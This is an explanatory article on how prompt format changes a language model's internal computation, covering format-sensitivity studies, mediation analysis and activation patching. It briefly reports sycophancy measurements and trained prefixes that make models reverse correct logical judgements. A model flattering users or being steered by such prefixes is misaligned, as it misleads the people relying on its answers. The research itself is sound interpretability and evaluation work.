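# How Prompt Format Changes a Language Model's Internal Computation: Causal Intervention and Mediation Analysis

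## What prompt format is and how a transformer reads it

A large language model predicts how a piece of text, called the prompt, continues. Prompt format is how the prompt presents a task, as distinct from what the task asks. It includes the labels on answer options, the punctuation and line breaks, the fixed wording around the question, and the choice between an instruction and a set of examples. Changing only the format can change the model's answer to the same question. Researchers have measured this effect for years by comparing the answers that different formats produce. Fewer studies look for the cause inside the model, by changing the numbers it computes while processing a prompt and recording the effect on the answer. This approach draws on causal inference, particularly mediation analysis, which studies the intermediate steps through which a cause produces its effect.

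### Format and content

Here is one question in four formats.

| Format | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Open-ended | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Lettered options | What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Perth D. Melbourne Answer: |
| Instruction only | Name the capital of the country. Australia: |
| Worked examples | France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Australia: |

The content is always a request for Australia's capital, but what the model has to do varies. With lettered options, the correct continuation is "B" rather than "Canberra". The instruction states the task, whereas with worked examples the model has to infer it from the pattern.

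Some format changes, such as replacing "Answer:" with "ANSWER:", have almost no effect on a prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined a small grammar for such changes. In this grammar, a prompt consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Lists also have a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper such as round brackets. Two formats count as equivalent if they share the same structure and descriptors, so they can differ only in separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering.

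Moving between rows of the table can change the question as well as its format. Answer options provide information, since a model that has never learned Australia's capital can still rule out Perth. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is a prime number?", have no single answer without their options. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, where they rewrote multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended ones. They kept an item only if at least three of four language models agreed that it had a unique answer, did not depend on its options and could be graded automatically. After that filter and a further round of review, human annotators judged that about 92% of a sample of rewrites preserved the answer and about 91% made sense on their own. A small part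 of any accuracy gap between these formats may therefore come from rewrites that changed the question.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes updates for every token position and adds them to the vector already there:

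new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the residual stream or any other vector that a component computes while processing the prompt.

A transformer layer may have 32 or more attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. A mask blocks later positions. The feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately, so only attention lets one token in the prompt influence the computation at another.

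After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for every token, so the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The logit difference, such as the logit for "B" minus the logit for "A", is therefore a convenient measure of which answer the model favours and by how much.

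A transformer predicts the next token from only the vector at the last position (Liu and Chu, 2026, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*). In the lettered prompt above, the last token is a colon. A colon carries no information about Australia, so attention heads must have moved anything in its vector that bears on the answer there, in one step or several. A bracket near the start of the prompt can also affect the answer only if heads carry its influence to the last position.

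A format change can also alter the end of the prompt directly, which probably explains a result in the same paper. Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and measured how much of the variation in the logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of eleven small models. But some of the templates end in "Answer:", while others stop right after the last option, where a letter is a much less natural next token, so the template's large share doesn't necessarily mean that the question has little effect on these models' logits.

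### How much format changes behaviour

In the best-known measurement, from 2023, Sclar and colleagues gave open models prompts with one or more worked examples and varied only the features in their grammar. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the best and worst format on a single task reached 76 percentage points. For the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on one classification task from 4% to 83%. These are extremes, and the median gap over ten randomly chosen formats was 7.5 points. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. The effects of small edits also did not add up in an orderly way. When the researchers made two edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times about a third of the time, which is what random shuffling would produce.

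Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that some of the measured sensitivity to prompt format came from the scoring rather than the models. Benchmarks often compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the output for an exact string, and both methods can mark a correct answer as wrong. Across 12 prompt templates on a science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

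*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The study tested seven tasks in five wrappers, such as plain text or a strict JSON object (a structured data format), and measured the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. The average difference was 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Phi-4. Much of Phi-4's figure comes from answers the scoring program could not parse. When asked for bare JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with a code-block marker, and its accuracy was below 1%. Mehta also capped outputs at 24 tokens, which left little room for an answer when a wrapper asked for reasoning first.

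Better scoring does not remove the whole effect, though. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers, and for 27% of the questions correctness still depended on the template. Average accuracy can stay the same while some answers become correct and others become incorrect. A master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures this by comparing the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the gap between the best and worst template for each example, averaged over examples. The two gaps would be equal if the same template were always best and the same one always worst. Instead, 54% of the per-example gap disappears in the dataset-level comparison, because which template works best depends on the example. An explanation of format effects therefore has to cover how format interacts with individual questions.

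Newer models also show format effects, at least for the larger change from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave 220 matched items to five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the share of non-sycophantic answers was 34% with answer options and 53% without them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 85% to 76% without the options. The sycophancy shift varied greatly between models and was 33 points for Opus 4.6 but only 3 for GPT-5.2.

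Training can reduce format sensitivity without removing it. Liu and colleagues counted the questions a model solved in all four of their formats, as a share of those it solved in at least one. This share was 16% for GLM4-9B. It rose to 21% after training on all four formats and fell slightly, to 15%, after extra training on multiple-choice questions alone. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 29% without any of this extra training. These percentages understate the models' consistency, because blind guessing solves half of the true/false versions, and a question solved only by a lucky guess still counts as solved in at least one format. Different phrasings of a task often pull a model's parameters in opposite directions during training, and Sadrieh's method resolves those conflicts before each update. It nearly halved the per-example variance in two small models, but gave no such advantage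 in two 8-billion-parameter models trained by updating small add-on matrices instead of all their parameters. Averaged over training methods, the gap between the best and worst template was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score.

### Why outputs and probes cannot locate the cause

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to the open-ended question and "A" to the lettered one. It may have failed to retrieve the capital when the options were present. It may have retrieved Canberra but failed to connect it with the letter B, or made that connection but still chosen "A" because of a general bias towards the first option. All three faults produce the same letter. Further behavioural tests can narrow down the cause. For example, shuffling the options would expose a bias towards "A". But these tests only rule out explanations that someone has already thought of, and they don't show which layer or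 head is responsible.

Scoring also makes the results ambiguous, because Gringras extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers but used a language-model judge for open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the 5-to-20-point shifts to the whole measuring procedure, and they are not evidence that the models became safer when the options were removed.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the prompt from the model's activations. Sclar and colleagues trained one on LLaMA-2-7B, using the last layer's activation vector at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its first word. After they compressed each vector from 4,096 numbers to 100, the probe identified which of ten formats the prompt used with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they analysed.

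This shows that information about format is present at the point where the model chooses its answer. It does not show that the model uses it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logit difference between two answers A and B at the last layer is

logit(A) − logit(B) = (w_A − w_B) · h

where h is the final vector and w_A and w_B are the matrix rows for the two tokens. Say that a change of format shifts h by some amount d. If d is at right angles to w_A − w_B, the dot product does not change and neither does the preference between A and B. A probe could still detect d perfectly. Two prompts in different formats are different strings of text, after all, and it would be surprising if a vector with thousands of dimensions kept no trace of that.

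The same reasoning applies approximately at earlier layers. Liu and Chu use a first-order Taylor expansion to approximate the change in an answer's log probability as g · d, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the log probability rises fastest. The change can therefore be no larger than the length of g times the length of d. They found that the length of d, the distance between the vectors of two equivalent prompts, grows through the layers, from near zero to about 70 in Llama3.2-3B. They explain prompt sensitivity by the resulting high upper bound. But the actual change can be much smaller than the bound, and it is zero if d points in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

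One of Sadrieh's experiments shows that a correlation with internal states can be misleading. Across training methods, models tended to score higher when their activations for different phrasings of one question were closer together, relative to those for other questions. Sadrieh then trained two small models to bring those activations together. The measure of alignment rose from 0.21 to 0.61 in one model and from 0.08 to 0.61 in the other, but neither model became less sensitive to phrasing, and the task score of one fell by more than four points.

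### The model as a causal graph

To find out whether a model uses some piece of internal information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Transformers are unusually well suited to this because their computation can be drawn as a graph that starts with the prompt's tokens and ends with the logits. Each activation can serve as a node, with arrows running to it from the activations used to compute it. The program code specifies every arrow, whereas researchers in medicine or economics have to argue about which arrows exist. The experimenter can also pause the computation at any node, change its value and let the rest run as usual.

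Let y(F) be the logit difference when the prompt is in format F, and let m(F) be the value of node m in that run. The experimenter keeps the prompt in format F but sets m to m(F′), its value when the same question is in format F′. If y moves towards y(F′), the information m carries about the format affects the answer. A node may have no such effect even if a probe can decode the format perfectly from its activations.

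Liu and Chu ran a coarse version of this experiment. They took pairs of equivalent prompts and, partway through the model, overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap between the two prompts in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the intervention. It shrank to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way up the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. So the difference in hidden states does contribute to the difference in output. But the result is weak evidence about where the difference comes from, because the overwritten vector contains the summed output of every component below that layer. It is also almost inevitable that the gap shrinks with depth, since a later intervention leaves fewer layers for the two runs to diverge again.

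Finer experiments set the values of individual heads, MLP layers or directions within a vector. Experimenters choose how finely to divide the graph, and knowing every arrow does not reveal what any node represents. Interventions require access to a model's weights, which the developers of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 do not release, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models of up to about 72 billion parameters. In those models, experimenters can set nodes by hand to split the effect of a format change into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that bypasses it.

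## Splitting a format effect into direct and indirect parts

Mediation analysis of prompt format treats a change from format a to format b as the cause and a logit difference, Y, as the outcome. The mediator, M, is the activation of some internal component. Its value is M(a) when a question is in format a and M(b) when the same question is in format b. Y(a, M(b)) is the logit difference when the prompt is in format a but the experimenter has set the mediator to M(b).

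Suppose the question is about Australia's capital, with options written as "A. Sydney" in format a and "(A) Sydney" in format b. Y is the logit for "B", the correct letter, minus the logit for "A". Combining the two formats with the two mediator values gives four runs. The results here are invented.

| Run | Prompt | Mediator | Y (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) | Format a | Left alone | 2.0 |
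| Y(b, M(b)) | Format b | Left alone | 0.5 |
| Y(a, M(b)) | Format a | Set to its format-b value | 1.1 |
| Y(b, M(a)) | Format b | Set to its format-a value | 1.3 |

In the two mixed runs, later components compute from the new value of M. Comparing each of the other runs with Y(a, M(a)) gives three effects:

total effect = Y(b, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a)) = 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5

natural indirect effect = Y(a, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a)) = 1.1 − 2.0 = −0.9

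natural direct effect = Y(b, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a)) = 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7

The total effect is how far the preference for "B" falls when the whole prompt changes format. The indirect effect is how far it falls when the prompt keeps its old format but the mediator, M, is set to the value it would have under the new format. The direct effect is how far it falls when the prompt changes format but M keeps its old value. The direct effect bypasses only M, so it may still pass through hundreds of other heads and MLP layers.

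Both formats use the letters A to D, so Y compares the same two tokens in all four runs. If one format used letters and the other used numerals, Y would need a more careful definition, because the correct token would be "B" in one ordinary run and "2" in the other, and either token could be more likely in a mixed run.

### Why the parts do not add up

The direct and indirect effects sum to −1.6, but the total is −1.5. Changing the mediator lowers Y by 0.9 when the rest of the model is processing format a (from 2.0 to 1.1), but by only 0.8 when it is processing format b (from 1.3 to 0.5). The difference is the interaction between the mediator and everything that bypasses it:

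interaction = Y(b, M(b)) − Y(a, M(b)) − Y(b, M(a)) + Y(a, M(a)) = 0.5 − 1.1 − 1.3 + 2.0 = 0.1

Adding it as a third part gives a decomposition that always works:

total = indirect + direct + interaction = −0.9 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −1.5

To get just two parts, the experimenter has to include the interaction in one of them. Measuring the direct effect with the mediator already at M(b) gives 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, which adds to the indirect effect of −0.9 to give the total of −1.5. Measuring the indirect effect with the prompt already in format b gives 0.5 − 1.3 = −0.8, which adds to the direct effect of −0.7 to give the same total. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that this choice is often somewhat arbitrary. In this example, the mediator carries 60% of the format effect under the first choice and 53% under the second.

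Papers on language models use these terms differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the −0.8 the "natural indirect effect" and the −0.9 the "pure indirect effect". *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which also gives −0.8. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses "direct effect" for the part of a component's influence that reaches the output without passing through later layers. That part would be included in the indirect effect as defined above.

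How large the interaction gets depends on how far the two formats push the model's activations apart. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the formula

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the mediator's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is a matrix for the average curvature of the function that turns the residual stream into Y. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if later layers respond to the two changes separately and add the results. It can be large when both changes are large and later layers respond to them in a strongly nonlinear way.

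They also ranked attention heads by each version of the indirect effect and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, the rank correlation was 0.996 for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was about 0.51 on two tasks whose prompts differed more, and on those tasks it fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. None of the tasks involved a change of format, but the formula applies to any change of prompt. The rankings should therefore agree closely when only the bracket style changes. Replacing an instruction with worked examples changes most of the prompt, so the list of important heads could depend heavily on which version the experimenter computes.

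An interaction is also informative in itself. A large one means that how a component responds to a format change depends on whether the rest of the model has received the same change. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that medical researchers should likewise treat interaction as information rather than a nuisance.

### From drug trials to language models

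The definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Researchers could already define a direct effect by holding the intermediate variables constant. An indirect effect was harder to define, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct route. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. For the natural direct effect, patients receive the drug but only the aspirin they would have taken without it.

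Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. The patient still recovers when treated, and that effect comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

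An ordinary trial cannot measure these quantities for an individual. To learn how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug, a doctor has to give the drug, and then can no longer observe that patient untreated. Randomly assigning patients to two groups does not solve this, so medical researchers need further assumptions, for example that no unmeasured factor affects both aspirin use and recovery.

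This obstacle doesn't arise with a language model, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt from the same starting state and set M to any value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used such interventions to study gender bias in GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The paper defines each effect as a relative change in this ratio, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

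The experiments on individual neurons (single numbers within an activation vector) used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. These experiments changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head.

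A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 well-chosen heads matched the effect of changing all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling others, so this match doesn't mean the other 134 did nothing. The heads' separate indirect effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect in every model, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total.

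For neurons in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret this as synergy between neurons, but much of the gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the logit difference by 0.047, regardless of what the others do. Each alone raises the probability ratio by about 4.8%, so their separate effects sum to 4.8. Together they raise the logit difference by 4.7, which multiplies the ratio by about 110 and gives a joint effect of 109.

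The worked example on brackets shows the same dependence on scale. In logits, the interaction is 0.1 and the total effect is −1.5. As relative changes in the probability ratio, the indirect effect is −59%, the direct effect is −50%, the total is −78%, and the interaction is 32 percentage points. The smaller interaction in logits is a good reason to use logit differences, although no scale removes every interaction.

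The effects of the heads were probably nearly additive because the prompts changed so little. Only one pronoun differed, and the average total effect on these sentences in GPT-2 small was 0.25, far below the effects for professions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the same explanation. However, their two rankings of heads on a gender-bias task correlated at only 0.60 in that model. Both findings can hold if most heads have effects close to zero, because a small interaction can then reorder them.

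### Choosing the mediator

Mediation analysis requires the researcher to choose M. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the options and what each is good for.

| Mediator | What the experimenter sets | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The whole vector a layer produces | There are few to test | It carries everything, including the content of the question |
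| Attention head | The output of one head | It shows which movements of information between tokens matter | Most heads do several jobs, and others can compensate for a missing one |
| Neuron | One number in a vector | It is the smallest natural unit | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Direction | One weighted combination of neurons | It can correspond to a single concept | There are infinitely many, so the search needs an extra trained model |
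| Subspace | Several directions together | It can hold a concept that needs more than one number | The search needs a hypothesis and closely matched prompts |

A whole layer is a bottleneck, so if the experimenter sets it to its format-b value at every token position, all later computation is identical to that of the ordinary format-b run. The indirect effect then equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero, whichever layer the experimenter picks. This split is correct, but it doesn't show where the format effect arises.

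Smaller mediators are more informative but harder to search. An experimenter can test every head in a model one at a time, and often every neuron, but there are too many sets of neurons to test them all, since n neurons form 2^n − 1 non-empty sets. Concepts often don't line up with single neurons, and using directions or subspaces as mediators avoids this problem. But the methods that find them fit new parameters to data, and the fitted direction may capture something the model does not use.

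Mueller and colleagues therefore choose the mediator to suit the goal. Heads, neurons or layers may be enough to locate a behaviour. To explain how the model produces it, they suggest starting with directions found without a prior hypothesis. They suggest subspaces for testing a specific hypothesis. For instance, a large indirect effect through one head would show that the head carries some of the effect of switching to lettered options. To test whether the model stores "answer with a letter" as a separate variable, an experimenter would have to find a subspace for it and change only that subspace.

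Measuring the indirect effect of a format change requires replacing a component's value with M(b), its value for the same question in the other format. Many experiments instead set the component to zero or to its average over many prompts. This tests whether the component affects the answer at all, so it also picks out components that do the same thing in both formats.

### Several mediators at once

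Suppose the whole effect of −1.5 runs through one head, which passes its information to the output through a second head. Setting the first head to its format-b value also changes the second, so the first has an indirect effect of −1.5. Setting only the second head to its format-b value also gives −1.5. The two indirect effects add up to −3.0, twice the total effect, so they cannot be shares of it.

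Extending Pearl's definitions to single paths can separate such cases. To measure what the first head contributes without the second, the experimenter changes the first head and holds the second at its format-a value, which here gives an effect of zero. Estimating path effects from medical data requires much stronger assumptions than estimating direct and indirect effects, but in a transformer the experimenter can run the computation.

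Non-additivity gets worse with more mediators. Two mediators in series create four routes from cause to outcome: through the first only, through the second only, through both and through neither. The effect along each route has eight versions, because each of the other three routes can be in its format-a or format-b state. Daniel and colleagues show that exactly 24 combinations of these versions add up to the total effect, one for each order of switching the four routes from a to b one at a time. Three mediators in series have eight routes and 40,320 orders, so a complete decomposition over the hundreds of heads in a language model is infeasible.

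Mediators that work in parallel can mask each other's effects. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers have identified 26 attention heads involved in this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared such prompts with versions in which no name repeats. When they inserted one name-copying head's activation from the normal prompt into the model's run on the altered prompt, the logit difference rose by 2.58. When they did the reverse, it fell by only 0.29. The second test alone would make the head look minor. Another head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.31 after they disabled the main name-copying heads.

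Groups of heads can have equally unexpected effects. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The remaining 118 heads helped the model when the 26 were intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 were replaced. A search for the heads behind a format effect runs the same risk if it tests heads one at a time and in only one direction. Testing suspected heads together and in both directions would catch many of these cases, but it can't cover every combination.

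### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually average each effect over many questions, which is misleading when a format helps on some and hurts on others. Suppose that format b changes the logit difference by −1.5 on one question and by +1.5 on another, and that the mediator's indirect effects are −0.9 and +0.9. The mediator carries 60% of the effect on each question, but the average indirect effect and the average total effect are both zero, so the share computed from the averages is undefined. This is a realistic concern for format because Sadrieh's thesis found that the best template often differs from one example to the next.

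Vig and colleagues dealt with opposite signs by filtering their main set of nurse-and-farmer sentences. They removed every example with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. This left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small and roughly doubled the average total effect, from 0.12 to 0.25. For the smallest model, the average rose about tenfold, from 0.012 to 0.118. Filtering makes sense for finding which components produce an effect where it occurs, but the resulting averages no longer describe a typical prompt.

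Taking absolute values would keep all the prompts, but a component that works against the format effect would look the same as one that carries it. Averaging separately over the questions that format b helps and those it hurts is better. Even when all the signs agree, a few large effects can dominate the average. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones, so the overall average of 112 mostly reflects the first group.

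## Copying activations between runs in different formats

Experimenters measure a component's indirect effect by activation patching, which means copying the component's activation from the model's run on one prompt (the source run) into the model's run on another (the target run).

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a simple version in six steps. For a change in bracket style, the steps are:

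1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. Both might ask for Australia's capital, one with options in the style "A. Sydney" and the other with "(A) Sydney".
2. Choose which activation to copy, such as the output of one attention head at the last token.
3. Run the model on the source prompt and store that activation.
4. Run the model on the target prompt, but overwrite the activation with the stored one and let the later layers compute from it.
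5. Compare the output, such as the logit for "B" minus the logit for "A", with that of an ordinary target run.
6. Repeat for other heads, layers and token positions.

A full study also repeats the procedure over many questions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest testing the whole residual stream first, then single components, and then the connections between them.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark. Patching doesn't detect components that do the same thing for both prompts, however important they are. If the question stays the same and only the format changes, patching should find the components that respond to format but miss any that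 retrieve "Canberra" the same way in both formats.

Small choices about the prompts can change which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on the sentences about Mary and John, where three attention heads in GPT-2 small do most of the name copying. Patching detected at most one of these heads when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method detected all three when they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

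### Restoring and disrupting an answer

A recovery score expresses the result of a patch as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

recovery = (Y_patched − Y_target) / (Y_source − Y_target)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it moved the output all the way to that of the source run. In the invented example from the previous section, the logit difference was 2.0 in format a and 0.5 in format b. The experimenter can copy the mediator's activation in either direction:

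restoring (from a into b) = (1.3 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.53

disrupting (from b into a) = (1.1 − 2.0) / (0.5 − 2.0) = 0.60

These are the two shares from the previous section, and they differ because of the interaction. The difference can be much larger than it is here. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call the two directions "denoising" and "noising", explain why using the example of a later component that depends on two earlier heads.

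| How the later component works | Restoring one head | Disrupting one head |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both heads | No effect | The answer is lost |
| Either head is enough | The answer returns | No effect |

Restoring a component's activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, while disrupting it tests whether the answer depends on it. When researchers disable a component, backup components often make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups made up for about 70%, so disruption revealed only about 30% of what the original component contributed.

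A later component's stored activation already includes the effects of the components before it, as in the earlier example of two heads in a chain. A high score when restoring that activation therefore does not show where the effect begins.

The better format varies from question to question, so copying activations in one direction restores some answers and disrupts others. Researchers therefore need to report which format supplied the activations as well as whether the answer improved. The recovery score is the change in output caused by copying, divided by the gap between the two formats' outputs, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. If the gap is only 0.1, a trivial change of 0.05 gives a recovery of 0.5.

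The same formula can score a whole circuit, which is a subset of components and connections thought to carry out a behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) keep the circuit's connections intact and fill all the others with activations from the contrasting prompt. They call the resulting score faithfulness and look for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the model's connections.

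### When positions do not match

Copying an activation from one run to another requires a matching position in the second run. If each label like "(A)" takes one more token than a label like "A.", the word "Melbourne" in the fourth option comes four positions later in the prompt with parentheses. Copying position by position would then replace one word's activations with another's. In GPT-2, which adds a separate vector for each position to the token's own vector, activations copied between correctly matched words would still contain information about the old position. Matching is harder when worked examples replace an instruction, since most tokens in one prompt have no counterpart in the other.

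One solution is to patch only the last token, which every prompt has. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this with ORION, a collection of 15 datasets that require a model to retrieve something from its prompt. Each prompt has a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as to name the city where the story takes place. They copied the entire residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another with a different story and a different request.

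In Pythia-2.8b, copying activations from the source prompt's run into the target prompt's run before layer 13 did not change the answer. Copying after layer 27 mostly produced the source prompt's own answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source prompt's request using the target prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers. If the source prompt's request was for the city and the target story was about Bob in Paris, the model output "Paris". The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task analysed, in models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. One exception was a simple pattern-copying task in the larger models.

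The method also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. So at these layers, the vector represents the request in a form that the model can use with either layout. The experiment does not measure how much of any accuracy gap between the layouts passes through the vector, because the source and target prompts also differed in content. Individual heads can also behave differently even when the pattern across layers is the same. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads helped to write the answer only for a particular city, such as Cusco.

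Another solution is to choose formats that differ by a single token. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", followed by the same question, so that every other token has an exact counterpart. They patched one head at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of the model's verse answer relative to its prose answer, counting every token of both. This is the cleanest comparison available, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend replacements of equal length. But it covers few of the format changes that matter in practice. It works for replacing the labels A to D with other one-token labels, but not for adding answer options to an open-ended question.

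When one prompt contains the whole of the other, the experimenter can match tokens by content. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained prefixes of 8 or 16 vectors to make models reverse correct judgements about syllogisms. These vectors go in front of the prompt and do not correspond to readable words. On logical forms not used in training, the prefixes changed 72–90% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

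A prefix of length m moves every token m places along, so Chen copied the activation at position i in the ordinary run to position i + m in the run with the prefix. With Y as the score of the prefix's target answer minus that of the correct one, the restoration formula was

R = (Y_prefixed − Y_patched) / (Y_prefixed − Y_unprefixed)

This is the recovery score with the ordinary run as the source. Chen copied the residual stream at one layer and compared three sets of positions. The results for the latest layer tested, excluding the final one, were:

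| Model | Layer | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Syllogism tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Patching only the last token would have missed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models. Restoring only the logical problem did not change the effect at this depth. Restoring every prompt token removed most of it, but those tokens also include the instructions, the explanation of the labels and the answer cue, which Chen did not patch separately. Chen also did not patch the prefix positions, so later layers could still read from them, which probably explains much of the remaining 18–26% of the effect.

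The low last-token figures may partly reflect the scoring. On Gemma's validity task, Chen compared the continuations "Answer: 1" and "Answer: 0". The model predicts the digit only after processing "Answer:", whose tokens can attend to the prefix and the other unpatched positions. The patched vector could therefore influence the digit only through attention. Last-token patching is most informative when the experimenter measures the very next token.

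When prompts differ in wording, researchers can group tokens by role. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, label spans of text with roles such as "subject", so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. They then add up the effects within each span and average them over prompts. Keeping positions separate matters because effects with opposite signs can cancel. For the names task in GPT-2 small, 17% of the top-ranked 1% of connections changed depending on whether the researchers allowed such cancellation, compared with 4% when they changed only the sample of prompts. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so the method can't compare a prompt that puts the question before the story with one that puts it after.

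Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for a larger change, from text to speech, in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*. They matched each written word to its stretch of audio and grouped the effects by the word's role. The effects were much weaker and more spread out for speech than for text. In both studies, the grouping makes effects comparable across prompts of different lengths, but it does not provide a way to copy a three-token span into a one-token span. Modica and colleagues patched speech only with speech and text only with text.

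Averaging removes the need to match individual prompts. An experimenter averages a head's output at the last token over many questions in format b, then inserts the average into a run in format a. Details of particular questions tend to cancel out, while what the format-b prompts share remains. But averaging also removes any part of the format effect that depends on the question, and this part is often large, judging by Sadrieh's results.

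### Variants and the questions they answer

Ordinary patching replaces a component's whole output and recomputes everything after it. Other interventions change less of the model or use a replacement value that does not come from a source run.

| Intervention | What the experimenter changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | One component's input to a chosen later component | By which route does the effect reach the output? |
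| Joint patching | Two components at once | Does one component's effect depend on the other? |
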